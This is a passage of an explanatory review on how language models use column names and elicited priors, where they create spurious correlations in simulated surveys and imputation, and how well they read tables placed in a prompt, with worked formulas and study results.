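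The clearest practical result comes from a related task, matching column names to scientific concepts. The Environmental Data Initiative, an online archive for ecological research, wanted to link 36,000 column names to a standard list of about 2,000 concepts. Ordinary text matching got less than 30% right on a labelled sample. Cai and colleagues got 83% right by expanding the names with Columbo and then running a trained matching program. The archive's staff now use the system for new tables and confirm, reject or correct each match by hand.

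## What do column names add when the model also sees data, and when do they mislead?

An analyst usually has at least a few rows of data as well as the column names. The names can provide information that is missing from a few rows, but they can also move a model's prediction away from what the rows show.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, measured how column names help and mislead models on 20 scientific data sets, whose subjects included concrete beams, tooth sizes and bus ridership. They gave each model between 0 and 100 complete example rows, then asked it to fill in the one missing value in a new row. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B, all older than today's leading models. All five had no tools and answered without reasoning first. Six of the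 data sets came out after the models' training cutoffs and eleven others had never been public, so memorised rows can explain little of the results.

The main score was R², which compares the squared errors of the predictions with the spread of the true values:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

A perfect predictor scores 1. Guessing the average of the test rows every time scores 0, and anything worse is negative. Ma and colleagues compared the language models with three statistical methods that use only the numbers: TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables, and XGBoost and random forests, which combine many decision trees. These are the median scores:

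| Example rows | 0 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, with names | −0.335 | 0.346 | 0.547 | 0.745 | 0.849 | 0.865 |
| Language models, no names | −13.4 | 0.003 | 0.311 | 0.582 | 0.762 | 0.825 |
| TabPFN | – | 0.015 | 0.236 | 0.657 | 0.825 | 0.908 |
| XGBoost | – | −0.008 | 0.250 | 0.677 | 0.773 | 0.865 |
| Random forest | – | −0.066 | 0.247 | 0.528 | 0.747 | 0.828 |

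Given only column names and no rows, the language models did worse than guessing the average. Wrong units explain only part of this, since even the best linear rescaling of their answers would have raised the median score to just 0.107. Models can often guess the sign of a correlation from two column names, but they can't predict the value in a particular row from names alone.

With five rows of data, the language models given column names beat the three statistical methods on 19 of the 20 data sets. Without names they did about as well as TabPFN, so almost all of that advantage came from the names, which added 0.343 to R². At 100 rows, names added only 0.04. In the table, correct names improved scores about as much as doubling the number of rows. For example, the models scored slightly lower with 10 rows and names than with 25 rows and no names, and slightly higher with 50 rows and names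 than with 100 rows and no names.

By 100 rows, the choice of model mattered more than the names. Gemini 3 Flash (0.917) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.907) matched TabPFN, while DeepSeek-V3.2 reached only 0.767. The tests used at most 30 input columns. Garnelo and Czarnecki found that Claude Opus 4.6 had trouble combining about thirty columns even though it could read each of them, so the results may not carry over to wide tables.

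Telling the models to pay attention to the column names made almost no difference. Letting them reason before answering also made almost no difference on the whole, and it cost about seven times as much.

### What the names have to match

If accuracy drops when someone changes the column names, the original names may have helped the model, or the new ones may have hurt it. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) makes this point about earlier experiments and uses neutral labels such as "feature_001" as the baseline. Ma and colleagues also used neutral baselines, omitting the input names in their main comparison and replacing them with codes in a second. Real names produced similar gains over both (0.334 and 0.305).

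They then broke the match between names and values in three ways, each time with five example rows:

| Names in the prompt | Gain in R² over no names |
|---|---|
| Correct names | 0.343 |
| Correct names, rescaled values | 0.234 |
| Input names shuffled among the columns | 0.046 |
| Names from an unrelated field | −0.063 |

For the rescaled version, the researchers multiplied or divided every column by its own hidden factor, between 5 and about 32. A column headed "width" still held widths, but their sizes were no longer plausible. The gain fell by about a third, which is roughly how much the models' knowledge of typical sizes had contributed. Shuffling also removed the knowledge of which column plays which part, and most of the remaining gain disappeared. The last 0.046 probably came from the target column's name, which was still correct and produced a gain of 0.063 by itself. Ma and colleagues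 call the match between names and values semantic grounding.

In these data sets, wrong column names mostly removed the benefit of having names but did not lower accuracy far below the level without them. One possible reason is that the model could detect the mistake from the values, as it could if a column headed "age" held numbers in the thousands.

The words inside cells also carry meaning. In nine data sets with text values, Ma and colleagues replaced entries such as "male" and "female" with arbitrary codes. Restoring the words added 0.214 to R², on top of the 0.274 from the column names. Analysts routinely turn categories into numbers before fitting a statistical model, but this discards information that a language model can use.

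### Swapping two names

To find out whether a prediction comes from the names or from the rows, Ma and colleagues built tasks in which the rows could not settle the question. One of them concerns how far a beam bends under a load. Depth matters much more than width, which is why a plank bends less on its edge than lying flat. With everything else fixed, the deflection is

$$y=\frac{C}{w\,d^{3}}$$

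where *w* is the width, *d* is the depth and *C* is a constant that the prompt did not reveal. In all five example rows the width and depth were equal, so the rows showed only that deflection falls with the fourth power of the size. They gave no hint about which column held the depth.

Suppose a beam 100 mm wide and 100 mm deep bends by 16 mm. Doubling its depth reduces the bending to 2 mm, while doubling its width reduces it to 8 mm. If someone swaps the width and depth column names, the answer implied by a row with the values 100 and 200 changes from 2 mm to 8 mm, and the answer for 200 and 100 changes from 8 mm to 2 mm.

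The researchers scored each pair of predictions on a scale where +1 means that the model followed the original roles, −1 that it followed the swapped roles, and 0 that it had no preference. If *f* is the original formula, *ŷ* the prediction, and *u* and *v* the two input values, the score is

$$T=\frac{\log\hat{y}(u,v)-\log\hat{y}(v,u)}{\log f(u,v)-\log f(v,u)}$$

For the beam, the median was 0.95 with the original names, −0.82 with the names exchanged and 0 with neutral labels. The same reversal appeared in all 25 formulas, which came from fields including chemistry, optics and soil mechanics. Gemini 3 Flash's answers were typically within 0.7% of the value the formula gave for the assigned names, while DeepSeek-V3.2's were typically 56% off.

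A swapped header would be very hard to catch in a case like this, because the example rows fit the correct and swapped headers equally well, and the model's answer looks reasonable under the swapped one. Equal columns are rare, but real tables have a milder form of the problem whenever two columns rise and fall together.

### When the rows contradict the names

Ma and colleagues next replaced some of the equal-input examples with rows that contradicted the names. In the beam task, these rows had unequal widths and depths, and their deflections came from the formula with width and depth swapped. A table with those two headers mixed up would look exactly like this, but so would real data that departed from the textbook formula, and a reader can't tell which has happened from the numbers alone.

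Across 12 of the formulas, five contradicting rows moved the median score from 0 to −0.86 when the labels were neutral. With the real names it started at 0.89 and reached only −0.24. The prior weight expresses this resistance as a share:

$$\text{prior weight}=\frac{T_{\text{names}}-T_{\text{neutral}}}{1-T_{\text{neutral}}}$$

It is 0 if the names have no effect and 1 if the model ignores the rows. With five contradicting rows it was (−0.24 + 0.86)/(1 + 0.86), or 0.33, and the average over one to five such rows was 0.43. The models differed widely:

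| Model | Prior weight | Starting probability of the textbook relation | Factor by which each contradicting row raises the odds against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.81 | 0.92 | 1.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.29 | 0.72 | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 1.07 |

The last two columns come from a Bayesian account of the results, fitted to a longer version of the test with 20 example rows. Bayesian reasoning starts from the prior and updates that belief with each piece of evidence. Here the belief is the probability that the textbook relation holds, and after *k* contradicting rows it is

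$$p_k=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-kb)}}$$

where *a* reflects the strength of the prior and *b* the force of each row. Gemini 3 Flash started at 0.92, or odds of about 11.5 to 1. Each contradicting row divided those odds by about 1.5, so it would take roughly six rows to bring them level.

The account fits the overall trend better than the details. Ma and colleagues fitted it to prompts with up to five contradicting rows, then used it to predict the prior weights for 8 to 20 rows. For four of the models, predicted and observed weights correlated at 0.87 or higher. This is limited evidence of a good fit, because each model had only four points and any two falling curves will correlate strongly. On single formulas, the predicted scores were typically off by 0.26 to 0.58 on a scale from −1 to +1. The account fitted DeepSeek-V3.2 poorly.

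Soil shear strength shows how strong a prior can be. The strength of a soil is its cohesion plus a fraction (0.36 in this task) of the pressure on it. A cohesion of 100 kPa and a pressure of 200 kPa give 173 kPa, while swapping their roles gives 236 kPa. Under neutral labels, five contradicting rows brought the median score to −0.97. With the real names, it stayed at +1.00 even when all five rows contradicted them, a prior weight of 1.00. In the longer test, Claude Opus 4.5 still followed the names when all 20 rows contradicted them.

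Relying on column names over the rows helps when the header is right and the rows contain errors, but it does harm when the header is wrong or the rows record something new. Ma and colleagues suggest using a model with a low prior weight for data that may depart from established knowledge. That advice needs some care, because in their results DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest prior weight but also responded least to each contradicting row, so it was not simply more open to the data. GPT-5.2 looks like a better compromise, with a moderate prior weight and the strongest response to evidence. A simple test for any model would be to run the same prompt with neutral labels, since a large difference between the two predictions shows that the names strongly influence the prediction.

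Examples can also weaken a model's use of correct knowledge. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, gave GPT-5.2 problems that it could solve with a standard formula, then added ten solved cases generated by the same formula. Accuracy on economics problems fell from 88.3% to 72.7%, and a single solved case lowered it to 76.4%. In a problem about two competing firms, the model derived the right quantity but then estimated the consumers' benefit by interpolating between the examples, which gave 1,544.8 instead of 1,481.5. In geoscience, however, the examples raised accuracy from 55.3% to 68.7%, mainly because they corrected the convention the model used for some formulas.

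Ma and colleagues also see this as Bayesian updating, with the prior counting for less as examples accumulate. That explains only part of it, because examples that agree with a formula should make a Bayesian reasoner more confident in the formula, not lead it to a worse method.

### Using a model's beliefs as a statistical prior

An analyst can ask a language model once what to expect, then pass the answer to an ordinary statistical method, which makes the predictions instead. The method does the arithmetic exactly, and the analyst can inspect its assumptions.

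*LMPriors* (Choi, Cundy and colleagues, 2022), an early example, used GPT-3 to choose columns by name and description. When the researchers mixed columns from a census file into breast cancer data, a classifier's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 85.1%, and GPT-3's selection restored it. But GPT-3 also kept some census columns, such as age and gender. Both are sensible predictors of breast cancer, but these values belonged to unrelated people, so any link to the diagnoses was spurious. In a second test, GPT-3 correctly identified which of two variables causes the other 83.5% of the time. Adding a statistical method that used the data raised this only to 84.5%.

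Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, asked for more detail. Their models gave a best guess and a standard deviation for each regression coefficient. The researchers put the question in 100 different wordings and pooled the answers into a prior, which standard Bayesian software then combined with the data. For a single column, the combined estimate is

$$\hat\beta=\frac{m/\tau^2+n\,b/\sigma^2}{1/\tau^2+n/\sigma^2}$$

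where *m* is the model's guess, τ its stated standard deviation, *b* the estimate from *n* rows and σ the noise in the data. Suppose the guess is 0.5, 20 rows give 0.1, and σ is 1. If the model states a τ of 0.2, the result is 0.32, slightly closer to the guess than to the estimate from the data. If it states 1, the result is 0.12. An overconfident model can therefore do a lot of damage with a wrong guess.

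Capstick and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and a version of DeepSeek-R1 on five medical data sets and one artificial one. The most useful result came from predicting urinary infections in people with dementia, where each label required a urine test. The data were private, so the models could not have memorised them. With the prior elicited from the language model, the predictor reached its peak accuracy after about 15 labels, 220 days earlier in the study than without it. However, the comparison was with a single generic prior centred on zero, which is easy to beat.

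Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, set a harder test. They compared priors elicited from Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with the best of several methods that also start from zero but use the data to set how far to move. On 20 rows of New York house sales from May and June 2026, Gemini's prior lowered the error by 10% against the generic prior but by only 5.8% against the best alternative. The advantage was gone by 100 rows. On 18 further problems, the prior clearly helped on six, by 1.7 to 7.4%, and clearly hurt on four, by 8.8 to 57%. Most of this evidence also came from Gemini. Two of the four problems where the prior hurt were artificial data sets whose descriptions did not match how the numbers were generated.

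The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer. Errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 in most comparisons between repeated answers, reworded prompts and the two companies' models, which casts doubt on the value of using 100 wordings of a prompt. Much of the shared error arose because the models gave the effect of each column alone, while a regression needs its effect with the other columns held fixed. For instance, larger houses have more bedrooms and cost more, but an extra bedroom in a house of the same size may add little to the price. The models' stated uncertainty was also unreliable, since their 95% intervals contained from 10% to all of the true coefficients.

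Zou and Liu also tested mislabelling by giving the New York columns neutral names and attaching the true descriptions to the wrong columns. Gemini's prior followed the descriptions in all 20 arrangements, and the error rose to 10% above that of the generic prior. When the columns kept their real names and only the descriptions moved, the prior hardly changed on 17 of 28 problems, so a good name can limit the effect of a wrong description. Misplaced descriptions raised the error by up to 53% on a file about building energy use, where the column names, X1 to X8, gave no clue to what the columns contained.

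A safer method mixes the elicited prior with a neutral one and shifts the weight towards whichever fits the rows better. In the building energy case, this cut the worst increase from 53% to 7.9%. A simpler rule that either accepted or rejected the elicited prior outright was less reliable, and accepted a harmful prior in every trial on a set of air quality measurements.

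## When do models report or create relationships that the data do not contain?

A wrong expectation does limited harm when a statistical method can weigh it against the data. It does more harm when a language model draws the conclusion itself or fills in table cells with its guesses. An analyst can catch a misreported relationship by recalculating it, but not if the model's guesses created that relationship in the data.

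### Seeing a difference in equal evidence

Psychologists call it illusory correlation when people see a link between a group and a kind of behaviour that the evidence does not show. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models for this tendency on three tasks, with 100 people per task for comparison.

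The community task used 39 statements about animals in two groups, such as a squirrel who shared his winter nuts. After reading them, the model chose the group from which it would prefer a new teammate. One group had twice as many statements as the other, but the share of good acts was identical:

| | Good acts | Bad acts | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 18 | 8 | 69.2% |
| Smaller group | 9 | 4 | 69.2% |

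Across these 39 statements, the correlation between group and behaviour is exactly zero. In the investment task, which had the same design, the model read 16 good and 8 bad reports about one company and 8 good and 4 bad about another, then had to buy one of the two stocks. In the conspiracy task, the model read about two suspicious coincidences and rated how likely the events were to be connected, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal). Each model did each task 100 times.

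| | Chose the smaller group | Chose the smaller company | Connection rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 6% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.89 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17% | 48% | 5.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 28% | 37% | 4.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 66% | 5.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32% | 30% | 4.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17% | 23% | 6.46 |

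The newest of these models, GPT-5.2, came out in December 2025, so the results don't cover today's leading models.

Mai and colleagues treat an even split as the neutral result and conclude that most models link good behaviour with the larger group more strongly than people do. But a slight preference for the larger group is rational. Suppose a chooser starts with a flat prior on the rate of good acts. After *g* good acts out of *n*, the expected rate is (*g* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which gives

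$$\frac{18+1}{26+2}=0.679\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{9+1}{13+2}=0.667$$

The larger group is the slightly better choice because its longer record is stronger evidence that its rate is above one half. The task allows no ties, so even this small advantage justifies choosing the larger group every time. GPT-3.5's 4% therefore doesn't show that it inferred a strong link. By this standard, the people, who split almost evenly, chose worse than the models.

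A control test is harder to explain this way. The larger group had the worse record, with 16 good acts out of 24 (67%) against 9 out of 13 (69%). A flat prior favours the smaller group, by 0.667 to 0.654, yet GPT-5.2 chose it only 31% of the time and GPT-4o only 22%. A more sceptical prior could still justify choosing the larger group. Starting as though each group had already done three good and three bad acts puts the larger group ahead, by 0.633 to 0.632.

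The experiment shows that the amount of evidence can outweigh a small difference in rates, but it doesn't prove that the models reasoned badly. The models did use rates when the amounts were equal. With 13 statements per group, GPT-5.2 chose the group with nine good acts, rather than the one with seven, 71% of the time.

The same tendency would favour a supplier with 26 deliveries on file over an equally punctual one with 13. Choosing the first supplier may be sensible, but reporting that it is more punctual would be false. Some of the models' explanations made this kind of mistake. One example from Mai and colleagues describes a group as having "more positive and helpful examples, creating a better overall impression".

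Mai and colleagues also tried a cautionary prompt on three small open models. For the two choice tasks, they instructed the model to label each statement, calculate each side's share of positive statements and ignore the totals, and included an example in which 4 out of 5 equals 16 out of 20. In the community task, DeepSeek's share of choices for the smaller group rose from 28% to 50%, but Llama's rose only from 17% to 25% and Gemma's from 11% to 24%. Small models may have followed the instructions without counting correctly. A program that counted the labelled statements would have returned 69.2% for each side.

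A general instruction to think step by step, tested more widely, also had a limited effect. It narrowed the average gap between models and people in the community task from 31 to 20 percentage points.

### Taking a coincidence for a cause

Even a real correlation doesn't show what causes what. Customers who receive discounts may spend more because the discounts work, or because the shop sends them to its best customers. A table that lists only discounts and spending fits both explanations.

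The conspiracy task similarly tests whether a model infers a connection between two events that happen close together. In one scenario, an employee notices a jump in emails between the boss and a coworker, then learns the next day that a hoped-for promotion has fallen through. In the other, the families of three construction company owners stay at the same bed and breakfast, and later all three companies raise their prices.

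Mai and colleagues took 4, labelled "uncertain", as the answer that the evidence supports. That is debatable, since price-fixing is a reasonable suspicion when three competitors raise prices after meeting. The comparison with two rewritten versions of the scenarios is more informative:

| | Events in the wrong order | Original scenarios | Direct evidence of a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.60 | 5.89 | 6.71 |
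| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 6.24 | 6.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.62 | 5.94 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.67 | 4.58 | 6.70 |

All four models lowered their ratings when the supposed cause came after the effect. But GPT-5.2 rated a suspicious coincidence almost as highly as records showing that the coworker had influenced the promotion committee. Its ratings averaged 6.17 across a wider set of ten scenarios, so the result does not depend on two unusual stories.

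The cautionary prompt for this task, which asked for alternative explanations and a statement of uncertainty, lowered the three small models' ratings by 17 to 26%. Lower ratings are an improvement only where the evidence is weak, so a full test would also check whether the prompt lowers ratings for well-supported connections.

The scenarios contain no data table, so they can't give an error rate for causal claims in data analysis, but they do suggest that a model's confident explanation of a correlation is poor evidence of a cause. Models can often name the right cause from general knowledge, as GPT-3 did in the tests by Choi and colleagues, but an analyst should not assume that such an answer came from the table.

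### Exaggerated links in simulated surveys

Some companies and researchers now use language models as survey respondents. A program gives the model a profile, such as a 45-year-old conservative woman with a college degree, and asks how that person would answer. Repeating this for many profiles produces a table that looks like survey data, but every relationship between the profiles and the answers comes from the model.

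Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared such tables with the real answers of Americans and of people in 63 countries. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their measure was η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

$$\eta^2=\frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar{y}_g-\bar{y})^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

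where $n_g$ is the size of a group, $\bar{y}_g$ its average answer and $\bar{y}$ the overall average. Among real Americans, political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles. In the models' answers they explained 60 to 69%. Taking square roots puts these figures on roughly the same scale as a correlation, about 0.3 for people and 0.8 for the models. For confidence in banks, political views explained 1.5% of the real variation and up to 67% of the simulated variation.

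Asking a model for one answer per person can cause part of the exaggeration. Suppose 55% of conservatives and 45% of liberals agree with a statement. If the two groups are the same size, political views explain 1% of the variation in answers. If the model gives the most likely answer for each person, every conservative agrees and every liberal disagrees. Political views then explain all of the variation, even though each answer is the best single guess for that person.

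That can't be the only cause, because the exaggeration persisted when Chen and colleagues asked for a probability for every possible answer. With that prompt, the stronger Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated more than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on both surveys.

In the American survey, the typical excess in η² was smaller than the most striking figures, with a median of about 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt. The researchers simulated only about 100 people per question. With seven political groups, a sample that small gives an η² of about 6% by chance alone when the answers have nothing to do with politics. The human figures came from thousands of people, where this effect is negligible. Sample size may therefore explain some of the smaller excesses, but it can't explain the jump from 10% to more than 60%.

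The models sometimes produced large differences between groups whose real answers were similar. On whether government or individuals should be responsible for people's welfare, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points, while simulated people differed by 74. Chen and colleagues counted a difference as spurious if it was at most 10 points among real people and at least 25 among simulated ones. On the international survey, 28% of the comparisons for Sonnet 4.6 were spurious by this definition, and up to 41% for other models.

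Simulated answers can also be too closely related to one another. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 questions about work and organisational change. They compared the results with the real answers of 263 employees. The models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, both more recent than any in the tests by Mai or Chen and colleagues.

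The models used less of the answer scale than people did and inflated the correlations between questions. On a standard check of whether two sets of questions measure different things, 33% of the pairs failed in the human data, compared with an average of 67% in the models' answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė hypothesize that a model turns a profile into a general impression, such as "hardworking", and then answers different questions from that impression.

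The inflation also affected a common type of causal analysis. In the human data, employees with better attitudes to change were more engaged, and more engaged employees rated their own performance higher. The strength of this indirect path, which is the product of its two steps, was 0.16 in people and 0.42 in the median model. A researcher using the model's data would therefore get the direction right but find an effect more than twice as large.

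Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė then tested seven other paths that were not statistically significant in the human data. Four were significant in the pooled answers of 37 models, but pooling gives thousands of simulated employees, enough to make even tiny effects significant. The results for single models are better evidence because each had only 100 simulated employees. The median model still produced two significant paths out of seven, whereas a 5% false positive rate would produce about 0.35 on average.

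The same study found group differences of about the right size. Changing only a profile's role from employee to manager moved answers by an average of 0.49 standard deviations, close to the human difference of 0.46. Changing the level of education moved them by 0.33, against 0.44 in people, though the human figure rests on only 15 employees with secondary education. Changing gender moved them by 0.06, and the human data showed no significant difference. Stereotypes about American politics may be stronger than stereotypes about Lithuanian managers.

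Simulated experiments also give mixed results. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) reanalysed two public collections of GPT-4's predictions for experiments on people. GPT-4 predicted larger effects than the human data showed in 68.4% of comparisons from psychology and management experiments, and in 52.9% of those from American survey experiments, which is statistically indistinguishable from half.

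The way a program collects the answers can even remove correlations. Hou and Wang split the covariance of two answers, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, into a part within profiles and a part between them, where *X* is the profile:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2)=E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2\mid X)]+\mathrm{Cov}(E[Y_1\mid X],E[Y_2\mid X])$$

Among people with the same profile, those who trust banks may also tend to trust insurers. If the program asks about banks and insurers in separate requests and supplies only the profile each time, the model can't reproduce that link, and the first term is zero. The second term remains and depends on the differences between profiles that Chen and colleagues found to be exaggerated. One simulated table could therefore show too strong a link between politics and trust in banks, and too weak a link between trust in banks and trust in insurers.

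### Filling gaps with an expected relationship

Imputation can create a spurious relationship in a table that otherwise contains only real data. Suppose two columns, *x* and *y*, each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their true correlation is ρ. A share *m* of the *y* values is missing at random, and a model fills each gap with *bx*, where *b* is the correlation it predicts.

For standardised columns, the correlation is the average of *x* times *y*. This average is ρ in the rows with real values. In the filled rows it is the average of *x* times *bx*, which is *b*. The covariance in the completed table is therefore (1 − *m*)ρ + *mb*. The real *y* values have a variance of 1 and the filled ones a variance of *b*², so the completed column has a variance of (1 − *m*) + *mb*². Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation gives

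$$r=\frac{(1-m)\rho+mb}{\sqrt{(1-m)+mb^2}}$$

Suppose two columns are unrelated, the model expects a correlation of 0.5, and 30% of the values are missing. The numerator is 0.15 and the denominator 0.88, so the filled-in table shows a correlation of about 0.17. With 1,000 rows, the usual significance test would give a correlation of that size a p-value below one in a million. The complete rows alone would show a correlation near zero.

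These figures illustrate the mechanism and don't measure any language model. Real answers would not lie exactly on a line, and the model might learn from the complete rows instead of relying on the column names. The same formula gives the results for other cases, and the last column shows what happens if the filled values also include random noise:

| True correlation | Correlation the model expects | Share missing | Result without noise | Result with noise |
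|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 30% | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| −0.3 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.13 | 0.10 |

In the third row, the model's expectation is exactly right, but the correlation is still too high because the filled values all lie on the line, while real values scatter around it. Van Buuren (2026), in *Predicting missing values*, found the same effect in a simulation without language models. With half the values missing, filling the gaps with the best predictions raised a correlation from 0.48 to 0.60.

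The remedy is to add enough noise to the filled values to restore the scatter of the real ones. In van Buuren's simulation, this brought the correlation back to 0.48. It also doubled the average squared error of the filled cells, so a test that scores only the accuracy of each cell would give a better score to the method that distorts the correlation.

Van Buuren's method estimated the relationship from the complete rows. A language model that fills gaps from its prior can also assume the wrong relationship, and adding noise does not correct that. With noise, the formula becomes (1 − *m*)ρ + *mb*, which equals the true correlation only if the model's expectation is correct. In the first row of the table, noise lowers the spurious correlation only from 0.17 to 0.15. In the last row, a real negative relationship still turns positive.

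Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, measured how much a relationship in survey data changes when language models fill in missing answers. They took 140 questions from American opinion surveys, drew 500 respondents for each and deleted half of the answers. Two open models from 2025, Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-120b, estimated a probability for each possible answer, and a program drew each missing answer from those probabilities. The program did this five times so that differences between the completed tables would reflect the uncertainty. The researchers then calculated the standardised regression coefficient linking each opinion to political ideology.

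The table gives the median error in that coefficient and the share of 95% intervals that contained the correct value. The deletions were either completely random or depended on the respondent's ideology.

| Method | Error, random gaps | Intervals correct | Error, gaps tied to ideology | Intervals correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the incomplete rows | 0.040 | 96% | 0.046 | 91% |
| Qwen3, no examples | 0.064 | 64% | 0.081 | 60% |
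| gpt-oss, no examples | 0.045 | 76% | 0.064 | 65% |
| Qwen3, 100 examples | 0.036 | 84% | 0.061 | 78% |
| gpt-oss, 100 examples | 0.035 | 91% | 0.044 | 88% |
| Standard multiple imputation | 0.038 | 96% | 0.047 | 95% |

Without examples, both models made the coefficient less accurate than dropping the incomplete rows would have. This is consistent with the derivation, because the filled values included random variation but the relationship came from the model's prior. Adding 100 complete respondents similar to the one with the gap as examples largely solved this for gpt-oss. Its errors were then about as small as those of standard multiple imputation, a statistical method that also fills each gap several times. The intervals from gpt-oss were still too narrow, and Holtdirk and colleagues conclude that the statistical method remains the better default.

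Absolute errors give only the size of the change, so these figures don't show whether the models strengthened the link between opinions and ideology, as the simulated surveys would suggest, or weakened it.

Agreement from a second model is weak evidence that a relationship is real if both models make similar errors. *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) compared measures of economic policy uncertainty from several leading models of the time and found that their errors, measured against human labels, were clearly correlated. A model's errors in one column can also correlate with its errors in another. Suppose a model fills two unrelated columns, errors make up 20% of the variance in each, and the errors correlate at 0.7. The columns will then correlate at 0.14, and a second model with similar errors would reproduce that correlation.

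## How well do models read a clean table placed in the prompt?

A model can also make a false statement about a table because it misreads the cells. Researchers measure this with tidy tables, mostly from Wikipedia, and questions a person could answer by pointing to a cell.

### Elementary tasks

Sui, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Table Meets LLM*, ran an early systematic test of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It had seven tasks, and each prompt contained one solved example. These are the scores with the tables in HTML, the markup language of web pages:

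| Task | What the model must give | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table partition | The first and last cells of the table | 97% | 98% |
| Merged cell detection | The column of a cell that spans several | 77% | 81% |
| Size detection | The number of rows and of columns | 67% | 83% |
| Column retrieval | The name of the column with a given number | 63% | 69% |
| Reverse lookup | The value at a given row and column number | 47% | 59% |
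| Cell lookup | The row and column number of a given value | 44% | 73% |
| Row retrieval | All the values in the row with a given number | 42% | 50% |

Both models could tell where a table began and ended, but GPT-4 listed the contents of a numbered row correctly only half the time. The scores somewhat understate the models' accuracy, because the researchers removed questions that GPT-3.5 always got right. The column retrieval task asked only for a name from the header, and no task required a model to list the values in a column, so the test doesn't show whether columns are easier to read than rows.

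Without the solved example, GPT-3.5's score fell from 44% to 9% on cell lookup and from 67% to 17% on size detection. One example can show a model whether the header counts as a row and whether numbering starts at 0 or 1, but it can hardly teach the model to read tables. The test was therefore probably measuring whether the model counted rows and columns the way the test expected, as well as its ability to read tables.

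*Uncovering Limitations of Large Language Models in Information Seeking from Tables* (2024) tested 12 models and found a similarly poor grasp of table structure, with only GPT-4-turbo doing passably.

### Why a column is harder to follow than a row

Row-by-row text keeps a row together but spreads a column out, as the customer table showed. In this invented sales table, the number before each cell is its position in the sequence:

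```
 1 region    2 Q1    3 Q2    4 Q3
 5 North     6 12    7 15    8 11
 9 South    10  9   11 14   12 16
13 East     14 20   15 18   16 15
17 West     18  7   19 10   20 13
```

The cells in the East row sit next to each other, with the label first. But to tell that East's 18 is a Q2 figure, the model has to connect position 15 with position 3, and the only clue is that both come third in their line. Adding up Q2 means picking out four values and skipping the nine cells between them. Writing the table out column by column would keep each quarter's values together but separate each region's.

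Models connect distant tokens through attention. At each token, the model takes a weighted average of information from the tokens before it. *NeedleInATable* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) plotted these weights for Markdown tables and found two common patterns. In one, the weights were concentrated on cells in the same column, which are one row's length apart, and in the other, on nearby cells in the same row, especially the row's label.

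A model that follows rows and columns in this way can answer "What did East sell in Q2?" by finding "East" and "Q2" and then the cell where the two meet. It gets much less help with "What is in row 3, column 3?", which has no words to match. Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared these two kinds of question on 750 tables:

| Model | Finds the cell by position | Finds the cell by content |
|---|---|---|
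| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 68% |
| QwQ-32B | 35% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% | 81% |

GPT-4o wrote the content questions, and the researchers kept only those where its own answer matched the target cell, which favours GPT-4o in the last column. This can't be the main cause of the difference between the two columns, because the difference is even larger for Llama. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B did best on position. They reason in writing before they answer, which lets them count through the rows.

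Even DeepSeek-R1 struggled with HTML tables that had several levels of header, finding only 10% of cells by position, compared with 72% in Markdown. HTML lets one header cell span several columns, which Markdown doesn't, and this probably made the column numbering unclear.

An analyst who needs to refer to rows by number can add a column of row numbers, so the model can find a row by reading its number instead of counting rows.

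### What newer models still get wrong

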